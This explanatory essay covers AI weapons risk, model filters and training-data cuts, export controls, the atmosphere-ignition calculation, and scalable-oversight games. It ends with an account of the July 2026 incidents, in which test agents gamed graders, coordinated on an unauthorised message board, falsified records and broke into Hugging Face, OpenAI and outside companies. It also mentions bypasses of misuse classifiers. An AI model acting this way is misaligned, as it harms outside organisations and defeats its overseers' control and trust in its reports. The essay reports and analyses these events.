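Carlini and colleagues still expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run. They point to fuzzers, tools that bombard a program with random input to see what breaks. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard part of keeping software secure. Defenders can also use a model to check new code before anyone else sees it. The danger is in the short term. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws the model had found. Attackers can also use a public patch to find the original flaw while many computers have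 yet to install the patch. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), the model could turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working exploit in hours, a task that used to take weeks.

Biology has a similar problem. Many gene therapies use adeno-associated viruses, small viruses that can carry a useful gene into a patient's cells. Designers alter the virus's outer shell and need to know whether it will still assemble. Anthropic tested how well several AI models could predict this for unpublished designs from the company Dyno Therapeutics. Its Mythos models, which it had not trained for the task, beat AI systems built specially for proteins. Anthropic concluded that the ability could speed up gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict, so doing well on this test is far from being able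 to design a weapon. But here too, the ability appeared unplanned as the models improved in general.

### Anthropic's filter

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. It gave access to eleven partners, among them Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems before similar models became common. By June these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was admitting about 150 more organisations. This first arrangement limited who could use the model but did not separate its dangerous abilities from its useful ones, so everyone without access also went without its help in writing ordinary software or doing research.

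On 9 June Anthropic tried to give the public the abilities that weren't dangerous. It launched two products built on one model. Claude Mythos 5 went to the approved partners, and Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange for signs of misuse. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. The classifiers also look for distillation, the practice of training a rival model on another model's answers, because a copy of Fable 5 might have no safeguards.

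In Anthropic's tests the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks, although nobody in those tests was trying to get around them. Outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal bypass, one that would unlock a wide range of forbidden help, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made some progress towards one in a brief early trial. Anthropic says that preventing every bypass is probably impossible, and that it aims to make bypasses slow and expensive enough to catch before anyone uses them widely.

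Fewer than 5 per cent of sessions triggered a classifier, which suggests that removing the dangerous abilities took little else away overall, but some users lost far more than others. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked many requests it knew to be probably harmless, because a filter that stopped only obvious attacks would miss ambiguous ones, such as a request to search a program for flaws. In biology and chemistry it diverted most requests. A programmer building an online shop lost almost nothing, while a biologist lost most of what was new about the model. The filter was therefore least precise in the field that would produce cures for disease, the benefit AI leaders promise most often.

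Anthropic has been narrowing the filters since. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that in September the company expected 85 per cent fewer interventions on medical and biological questions, and roughly 60 per cent fewer on cybersecurity for some users. Better classifiers or a greater tolerance for risk could explain the drop, and the percentages alone don't show which. In October Anthropic introduced three tiers of access for security professionals, with fewer blocks for those who qualify. It had already planned to give selected biologists a version of Fable 5 with the biology filter off and the cybersecurity filter on.

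The classifiers provide a kind of separation, since Anthropic can allow one field for a laboratory and another for a security firm while the rest of the model works as usual for both. But the model keeps its full dangerous abilities behind the classifiers, and the separation depends on Anthropic holding the weights and monitoring the traffic, which it now stores for 30 days. This is more like guarding an enrichment plant than denaturing the fuel. If Anthropic published the weights or someone stole them, others could run the model without the classifiers and use those abilities.

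### Moonshot's cuts to the training data

The British institute and its American counterpart tested Moonshot's earlier open model, Kimi K3, and found that its safeguards did not block offensive hacking work, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Moonshot could not rely on a filter, so for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor announced in October 2026, it turned to the training data.

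Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model became steadily better at exploiting flaws as its training continued. Moonshot traced this to security material scattered through the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model practises tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Maier says nobody trained the model to hack on purpose, which slightly overstates the case given those exercises. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

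Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system. Each model received the code and a short hint, and had three attempts to write a working exploit. The version without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released model solved 81 per cent. The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 per cent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

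Without the cuts, then, the new training would have raised the score by 57.2 points. Removing the material about hacking reduced that gain by only 9.5 points, or about a sixth, presumably because most of the improvement came from getting better at code in general. Put more favourably, the cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. That is a real reduction, but an attacker who fails nearly one time in five can move on to another target.

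The model remained useful. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives it 65.7 per cent, just behind the 66.4 per cent of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot aimed to avoid an open release that would push hacking ability beyond what already exists. It did not claim to have made the model harmless. Moonshot reports that another open Chinese model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7 per cent on the same test, so K3.1 Pro meets that aim. But the aim is weak, because it permits any level of danger that somebody else has already reached.

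Competitors reach those levels quickly. The British institute estimated in the summer that leading open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months before them, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research. If that gap held, open models would have matched Mythos Preview some time between August and November 2026. Anthropic's partners would have had until then to repair their software before anyone could download a model with similar hacking ability and no filter.

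Open release affects Moonshot's method less than Anthropic's. Moonshot's model lacks the filtered knowledge, so every copy has the same gaps and there is no filter to switch off. But Moonshot cannot recall the model, see how people use it or correct a mistake, and anyone with enough computing power can train it further on the missing material. Such retraining would restore little, since the cuts made a difference of only 9.5 points.

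Filtering worked better in a more thorough experiment. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained several language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some of the models, they first filtered out training text about biology that might help someone make a biological weapon. They used a list of suspect terms to flag documents, then a classifier to judge the flagged ones. This added less than 1 per cent to the computation. The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

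They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, tend to fail within a few dozen steps of retraining meant to undo them. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text on biological threats, more than ten times as much as the earlier methods withstood. This is the best evidence so far that a developer can release an open model that lacks certain knowledge and expect the gap to last for a while.

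The experiment probably got a better result than Moonshot's for two reasons. O'Brien and his colleagues filtered the data from the start of training, whereas Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on top of K3, so its cuts could not remove what K3 had already learned in its basic training. The subject matters too. Dangerous biology consists partly of specific facts that a model cannot easily guess if it has never read them. Exploiting software is closer to a skill, which a model can develop from ordinary knowledge of how programs work.

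The biology result is less reassuring for frontier AI because the filtered models could still use the dangerous information when the researchers supplied it with the question, and today's agents can search the web for what they lack. Kimi K3 is also about 400 times larger than the models in the experiment, and larger models reason better. In Anthropic's virus-shell test, general reasoning about biology was enough to beat the specialists. As models get better at reasoning, a developer would have to remove more and more harmless biology to keep them from working out the dangerous part.

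### Narrow systems and the promise of abundance

Filters and cuts both try to take something away from a general model. Another approach is to build only the useful part, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold shows that this can work. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Finding that shape by experiment could take a laboratory months or years. Google DeepMind has published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and Demis Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. AlphaFold cannot write code, hold a conversation or carry out a plan, so it cannot carry out a cyberattack.

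Some researchers want to make this the general pattern. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that the worst danger comes from systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. He would let companies build systems with one or two of these properties but not all three. He argues that these limited systems could provide most of what people want from AI, including better medicine.

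Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers behind modern neural networks, proposes building AI that is general but not autonomous. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues describe a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One would develop theories to explain what people have observed, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, attaching a probability to each answer. Neither part would have goals of its own or act in the world. Scientists could use the system to plan experiments, and companies could use it to judge whether an AI agent's next action was likely to do harm.

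If this worked, it would remove much of the risk of misalignment, including the kind of attack on an outside software project that Mythos 5 carried out during a British test in July 2026. It would do less about misuse. A system that understands viruses well enough to help a vaccine designer can also answer a terrorist's questions, whether or not it has goals. The missing autonomy is also fairly easy to add, because anyone can build an agent by repeatedly asking a question-answering system what to do next and carrying out its answers with ordinary software. Narrow systems reduce the risk of misuse more, but only by limiting the danger to their own field. A system that designs proteins cannot hack anything, but somebody could still ask it for a harmful protein.

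The main objection is that the abundance AI leaders promise depends on generality. In his 2024 essay, Amodei describes a virtual biologist that does everything human biologists do, including designing and directing experiments, and explicitly rejects the idea of AI as a tool for analysing data. That is why he expects decades of progress within a few years. Anthropic's account of Mythos 5 gives this some support. The company gave the model specialised protein-design software and no human help. The model chose where on each target a drug should attach, picked which programs to run and recovered when they failed. It found strong candidates for nine of the 14 targets. The specialised programs did part of the work, but the general model did the scientist's part, which is usually what slows drug design.

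AlphaFold also had the unusual advantages of a large public archive of protein shapes to learn from, built up over decades of laboratory work, and a right answer to check each prediction against. Researchers choosing which disease mechanism to attack have neither. Still, the claim that only general AI can deliver the cures comes mostly from companies that sell general AI, and nobody has put comparable money into narrow systems. A world that built only narrow systems would probably get only some of the promised cures, and get them later. Supporters of the narrow route can reasonably accept that, but an AI leader who promises a century of medicine in a decade cannot, because the speed comes from the general system he also warns about.

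### Export controls on a general-purpose technology

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz argue that the nuclear comparison is a bad guide to policy for three reasons. First, AI is a general technology, useful almost everywhere and not itself a weapon, whereas nuclear technology supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy and matters in world politics mainly because of the bomb. Second, governments can withhold plutonium and enriched uranium, but they struggle to withhold advanced chips, because people smuggle them and rivals learn to make their own or manage with fewer. Third, a country either has a nuclear bomb or does not, and even an old bomb changes its position, whereas AI becomes more valuable gradually as it improves.

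They conclude that an international AI agency modelled on the nuclear inspectorate would waste effort. They prefer to adapt the bodies that already set standards for medicines, aviation and telecommunications.

Some parts of Kahn and Horowitz's argument have held up better than others. In June 2025 they thought it uncertain whether AI's help with weapons of mass destruction was a real risk or a hypothetical one. The following year Anthropic withheld a model because of what it could do to the world's software. The jump from two Firefox exploits to 181 between one model and the next does not look very gradual either. AI's generality also supports a darker conclusion than theirs, because it explains both why AI is more than a weapon and why nobody has managed to remove its dangerous abilities. Regulators for medicines and for banks would be dealing with the same model, and neither could order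 its maker to take out the abilities that worry the other.

They were more accurate about how hard it is to withhold AI, as the US government found out in June 2026. Three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went on sale, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei imposing export controls on both. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the order required a licence to supply the models to anyone abroad or to foreign citizens inside the United States. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

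An official told Axios that another company claimed to have got past the safeguards on Mythos. The official said the administration had already failed to persuade Anthropic to delay the release, and that the models should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. Anthropic says the claim came from researchers at Amazon and concerned Fable 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality as they used the models, so it shut off both for everyone, including Americans.

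Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the bypass was narrow, that other companies' models could do the same things without one, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law. Its later tests supported its claim about other models. Several weaker models found the same flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's report, and every model tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic called the work routine defence that its filter had blocked only as a precaution. As with India's "peaceful" nuclear explosion of 1974, the dispute was over whether an act was peaceful or dangerous. Here the act was finding flaws, which is a step in both attacking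 software and repairing it.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding, which made the product slightly less useful. Bove (2026) called the outcome a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

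Officials were worried about hacking, but they could not license that ability alone, so the order also took away drug design and office work. It worked quickly because one company ran the models on its own servers and obeyed. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, notes that controls on software and data have historically done far worse than controls on physical goods. Draft Chinese rules published in October would ban the export of AI technology for generating malicious software and restrict AI tools that look for flaws. Such rules could stop a Chinese company from publishing its next set of weights, but they could not bring back weights that people had already downloaded.

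## The wartime calculation of whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In public, the atomic scientists warned about what governments would do with the bomb. AI leaders warn about misuse too, but they also fear misalignment, in which the system itself does harm that nobody intended. Some Manhattan Project physicists considered a danger of that kind in 1942, when they wondered whether the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on earth. They answered the question with a calculation, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, himself a physicist, has proposed that researchers attempt something similar for AI.

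### Teller's question

In July 1942 Oppenheimer gathered a few theorists at Berkeley to judge whether an atomic bomb was feasible. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among them. Teller was already thinking about a larger weapon, in which an atomic bomb would heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused and released energy.

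In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said that Teller came into the office one day and asked what the bomb would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. If the bomb started this reaction, the heat might start it in the next layer of air, and so on around the planet. Wiescher and Langanke write in *Manhattan Project Astrophysics* (2024) that Teller raised the fear and spread it.

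Oppenheimer took the possibility seriously enough to travel to Michigan to see his superior, Arthur Compton, who was on holiday there. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates the trip to July 1943, but Bethe's account and the date of the Berkeley meeting both point to 1942. Meanwhile, Bethe worked on the problem and found ignition "incredibly unlikely". By his account, Teller soon agreed, and so did Oppenheimer when he returned.

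Konopinski later worked through the question in detail at Los Alamos, and Teller credited him with the proof, according to Time's *The Work of Many Men*. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote a first report in 1943. The version available now is LA-602, which they wrote with Cloyd Marvin in August 1946, thirteen months after the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test. The wartime argument was probably similar to the one in LA-602.

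### Energy gained and energy lost

A reaction can spread through the air only if each newly heated region gains more energy from fusion than it loses. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller estimated both the gain and the loss. Where they were unsure of a number, they chose the value that made ignition seem more likely.

The three physicists first estimated how much energy fusion could add. Nitrogen nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide very fast, which requires enormous temperatures. The physicists assumed that every fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the figure for one of the more energetic ways the reaction can go. Nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei fuse, so in their most pessimistic version they assumed that it happened every time two nuclei touched. That gave each nucleus a target area of 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴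 square centimetres). Measured reactions of nitrogen with lighter particles had reached only about an eighth of a barn.

The energy gained per nitrogen nucleus each second is then

gain = ½ × n × σ × v × Q

where n is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air (4 × 10¹⁹), σ is the target area, v is the average speed at which nuclei approach each other and Q is the energy per fusion. The half prevents each pair of nuclei from counting twice. Because the speed rises with the square root of the temperature T, the formula comes to 0.42 × √T MeV per microsecond, with T also in MeV. At a temperature of 10 MeV, or about 116 billion degrees, each nucleus would gain about 1.3 MeV per microsecond.

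The heated air loses energy because its nuclei pass energy to the surrounding electrons, which give off X-rays when they swerve past nuclei. Air is so transparent to these X-rays that most of them escape. The physicists could calculate the rate of this loss from well-tested theory. They called the loss divided by the gain the "safety factor". If it is above 1, the heated air cools and the reaction dies out.

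The safety factor was large at low temperatures and fell as the air got hotter, reaching its lowest value, 1.6, just beyond 10 MeV. The three physicists called this the only disquieting feature of their results and gave two reasons not to worry about it.

First, no bomb could heat enough air. Heating a ball of air 57 metres in radius to 10 MeV would require splitting well over a million kilograms of bomb material, even if all the energy went into the air. A wartime bomb split only about one kilogram. Second, in a large enough fireball, the X-rays would strike hot electrons on the way out and on average carry off still more energy, an effect Compton himself had discovered. This would stop the reaction after roughly a hundred metres.

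They thought it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but allowed a distant possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way. They also warned that even if the reaction stopped after a few hundred metres, its shock and radioactivity might be catastrophic worldwide. They wanted further work because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

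### The odds attributed to Compton

In the best-known version of the story, Compton let the project go ahead because the chance of destroying the world was less than three in a million. Nautilus traces the figure to a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in The American Weekly, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Buck wrote that Compton had set this as the limit and that the scientists' estimate fell below it. Nautilus doubts how much of her interview with Compton took place, since many quotations repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word.

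The number has changed in the retelling. Horgan gives one in three million, and Tegmark and his colleagues give three in 100,000, which is ninety times higher. LA-602 contains a ratio of energies, not a probability.

Bethe rejected the figure when the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists revived the story in 1975, answering that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He had been more cautious after the war, when he told a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely", as Time reported. Neither statement supports Buck's version. Bethe also said that Compton never saw the calculations and went on worrying, which may be how odds got into the story. If Compton did have odds in mind, nobody has shown where he got them.

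The physicists at Trinity mostly treated the idea that the bomb could ignite the atmosphere as a joke. Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on it. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, was so stunned by the length of the flash that he briefly thought it had happened.

Teller was less dismissive of the risk from the first test than Bethe was. In October 1945 he wrote to Fermi that the test had carried a greater risk than a hydrogen bomb would, because the earlier conclusions rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. He saw not even a remote possibility that a hydrogen bomb would ignite the air. Its danger, he wrote, "does not lie in physical nature but in human behavior". Once the calculation had ruled out ignition, Teller's remaining fear was the same as the rest of the movement's.

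### The Castle Bravo test

Physicists in the same weapons program later made a bad mistake about a fusion reaction. On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test called Castle Bravo. *Experiment in Annihilation* cites newspaper columnists of the time who reported that officials expected four to six megatons and got about fourteen. The fallout sickened islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

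The error concerned the lithium in the bomb's fuel. The fuel combined lithium with deuterium because neutrons turn the isotope lithium-6 into tritium, another heavy form of hydrogen, which fuses readily with deuterium. Most of the lithium was lithium-7, which the designers expected to add almost nothing. But the very fast neutrons from fusion broke up lithium-7 too, producing more tritium and leaving a neutron free to cause further reactions.

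Experienced physicists with nine more years of data than the Trinity team were therefore wrong by a factor of at least two. An error that size would have wiped out a safety factor of 1.6. But Bravo's designers had in effect treated an unknown reaction as contributing nothing, whereas Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had used the highest value they thought possible for theirs. Bravo does cast doubt on whether any list of reactions is complete. LA-602 covered reactions between nitrogen nuclei, reactions between nitrogen and the hydrogen in water vapour, and reactions set off by the products of earlier ones, but Konopinski, Marvin and Teller admitted that they might have missed something else.

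Later work makes that unlikely. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory calculated the conditions under which a nuclear reaction would spread across a planet. Earth's oceans would have to contain about twenty times as much deuterium as they do, and igniting them would still take a bomb of 20 million megatons.

### A "Compton constant" for AI

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Tegmark and his colleagues define the "Compton constant" as the probability that people lose control of superintelligent AI. They argue that better estimates of it would matter for policy, as Compton's figure supposedly did for Trinity, though they call the Compton story apocryphal.

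"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" studies the idea that people could use weaker AI systems they trust to supervise stronger ones they do not. It treats this as a game between an overseer, called the Guard, and the system it watches, called Houdini. Each player has an Elo score, the rating used in chess. The Guard's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)), where d is Houdini's lead in points. If Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard wins one time in eleven.

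The researchers measured how a model's skill at a particular game depends on its general ability. For general ability, they used scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They assumed that skill at each game stays flat while a model is too weak to play, rises in a straight line as general ability grows, and levels off once the model has mastered the game. They then fitted these lines to real models' results in four games.

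People could oversee a superintelligent system in steps, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which would then check the next. The chain holds only if every step succeeds, so its chance of holding is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose a game favours overseers enough that a Guard (the overseer) is evenly matched with a Houdini (the system it oversees) 400 points above it in general ability. Direct oversight then works half the time. If each point of general ability adds a point of skill, putting a model halfway between them gives the Guard a 200-point advantage at both steps. Each step then succeeds 76 per cent of the time, and both together 58 per cent. If the game favours Houdini, extra steps only add chances to fail.

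With the best number of steps for each game, and a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimates were:

| Game | What the overseer must do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | judge which of two AI debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | find the hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | spot a flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | contain a hostile AI in a simulated conflict | 9.4% |

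A judge who guessed would be right half the time in Debate, so that result is less encouraging than it looks. Success rates fall further as the gap widens. The Compton constant is the probability of failure, so taking the Wargames result literally would put it at about 90 per cent.

The researchers also consider what happens if companies repeat the gamble. If each round carries a chance p of permanently losing control, the chance of still having control after k rounds is (1 − p)^k. At 10 per cent a round, that chance drops below half after seven rounds, and at 1 per cent, it does so after 69. Fewer rounds would therefore reduce the total risk even if nobody could make each one safer.

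### What a ceiling requires

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could do the calculation without knowing how often nitrogen nuclei fuse. They used the size of the nuclei to set an upper limit on the rate, and even at that limit the energy losses exceeded the gains. Air also has few ingredients, and nitrogen behaves the same way whether or not anyone is studying it.

Nobody can yet do this for AI. If researchers assume the worst about every unknown (that the system has harmful aims, hides them well and exploits every gap in oversight), they will conclude that control fails. That may be a reason to stop, but it is not an estimate. The games supply numbers only because the researchers replaced worst cases with averages measured on existing models, then extrapolated to stronger ones. They also acknowledge that the games are simple, that they tested single steps rather than whole chains, and that they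 told the models to deceive, whereas a model that had learned to deceive in training might do it differently. Real failures can take forms no game covers, as when agents attacked outside systems in July 2026.

It is also unclear whether the estimates describe anything companies do. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier AI company using these oversight methods in production. A more theoretical paper, *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), has a similar problem. In one of its examples, developers shift enough effort from improving AI to overseeing it to prevent runaway growth, but oversight still falls behind. The paper acknowledges, however, that its measure of adequate oversight, the ratio of oversight ability to AI capability, is an assumption. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction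 (or similarly bad outcomes)*, objects to the calculation itself, because it needs a defined hazard and he thinks "AI" is too vague a term to be one.

Tegmark and his colleagues answer that the alternative, relying on personal judgement, is worse. They note that Alan Turing and Geoffrey Hinton thought loss of control was the likely outcome, that Yann LeCun thinks the chance is negligible, and that Amodei put it at 10 to 20 per cent in 2023. Such figures are still personal judgements. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Other people can at least check a model's assumptions and rerun it on harder tests, which the researchers call the most important next step. They also point to the numerical safety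 goals that regulators set for aircraft and reactors, though those regulators can work from records of crashes and equipment failures.

This defence works well for comparing safety plans. A developer could use the model to decide whether an extra layer of supervision would help, even if every absolute figure were wrong. But it works badly for deciding whether to build the system at all, which is the decision in the Compton story, because a reported constant of 2 per cent would mostly reflect the company's choice of games.

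Some mathematicians hope to improve on this. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and then left mathematical research to work on AI safety, is setting up an institute to do so. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) writes that he joined its advisory panel because he did not know how worried to be. He calculates that mathematicians would save over eight million lives on average by cutting the probability of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. Tsimerman acknowledges that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more, especially in the short term.

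## The July 2026 incidents in which AI agents attacked outside systems

Tegmark and his colleagues had to instruct their models to deceive before they could measure how often an overseer would catch them. Between 21 July and 5 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Meta each disclosed that AI agents had attacked outside organisations or people during tests without being told to. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using tools such as a command line.

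The testers wanted to measure their models' skills, and nobody wanted an attack on an outsider, so none of the incidents was misuse. But every test asked the agents to hack something, so it isn't immediately clear how far misalignment was to blame and how far the testers were.

### What OpenAI's agents did

The largest incident began with a test called ExploitGym, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, which proves that the break-in worked. OpenAI runs such tests to learn how dangerous a model could be, so it had left off many of the safeguards in its customers' versions.

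Some of the tasks are impossible. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports an estimate by ExploitGym's designers that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be broken in the intended way. METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, examine the agents' records.

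From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone on a sealed virtual computer with no internet connection. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave notes for one another on an internal service that supplied them all with software. About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. They shared discoveries and divided up the work, and a few coordinators assigned jobs to many of the others. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved in the later attack were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

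Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything, and submitting those flags would have been enough to pass. But they had also found the paper describing ExploitGym, and concluded from it that a grader would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. They spent days trying to fool this grader, although OpenAI's version of the test did not include one.

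They turned to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, because they expected its systems to hold clues about the grader. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face passwords that users had left exposed online. The next day others got into the company's servers through previously unknown flaws. About 700 agents eventually took part, including more than 90 per cent of the 533 that had been active on the message board for at least four hours beforehand.

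OpenAI reports that the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained complete control of one. They obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform, and copied private test material into a public dataset. Hugging Face counted more than 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. These came from two models, each running as many copies, though the newspaper attributes them to two agents. The attack reached five customer datasets, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026). Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it released, though Dubach cautions that the agents may still have been able to make one.

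From 13 to 19 July agents also attacked OpenAI and gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI's security team noticed the attack on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion into its own systems, and connected the two events a day later. OpenAI could have known much earlier, because in late May one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet during training. In early July, managers dealing with an outage on the same internal service did not understand what had been happening there. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

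### The agents' reasoning

Models like these write out their reasoning before they act, so investigators could compare what the agents did with the reasons they gave. METR found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated over whether it was ethical to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when a different agent posted the word "GO" and a six-minute deadline.

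A few agents refused to take part. One proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and a second vetoed the email as manipulation of a real person. The wider group went on hacking. METR scanned the records of about 1,300 agents and found between three and six that considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. One that still had a lot of computing time left agreed to end its run early after other agents urged it to sacrifice itself. OpenAI thinks this cooperation grew out of deliberately training agents to work together on shared tasks.

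OpenAI traces the incident to four tendencies: cheating to earn a better score, persisting with tasks that seem impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. It reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that both complex cheating and unauthorised communication became more common as the run went on. Reinforcement learning would strengthen shortcuts that worked along with honest methods. These findings are good evidence that the model, as well as the test, contributed to the July conduct.

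OpenAI and METR differ somewhat on why the agents attacked. OpenAI calls the search for solutions online a primary driver, while METR thinks the agents mainly wanted information about the grader. An AI system sorted 100 of the attackers by their reasoning. It classified about 60 as seeking information about the grader and about 30 as seeking solutions or other agents' work, though METR did not check the sorting closely. METR's explanation fits better because many agents already had the right answer.

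METR's investigation was also limited. Its three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which helped choose the period and the questions and could remove confidential details from the report. METR says the removals did not affect its conclusions. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Many of the records ran to millions of words or word-pieces, so the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although copies of that model had joined the attack. They saw no sign that it lied to them but could not rule it out. About 7 per cent of the records contained entries that agents had falsified. The ones METR found were small experiments aimed at the imagined grader, and it found little evidence that agents were trying to hide from people.

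### Anthropic's and Meta's disclosures

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations. Anthropic had given each model a fictional scenario and a flag to find, and had told it that it had no internet access. But Irregular, the testing company that supplied the exercises, had left the connection open after a misunderstanding with Anthropic.

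The three models behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real in all four runs, and carried on each time. It reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry. Fifteen real systems installed it in about an hour, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. Its early reasoning recorded that this would be a real attack, and "NOT okay", if the internet were real. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.
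- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When it concluded that the company was real, it stopped.

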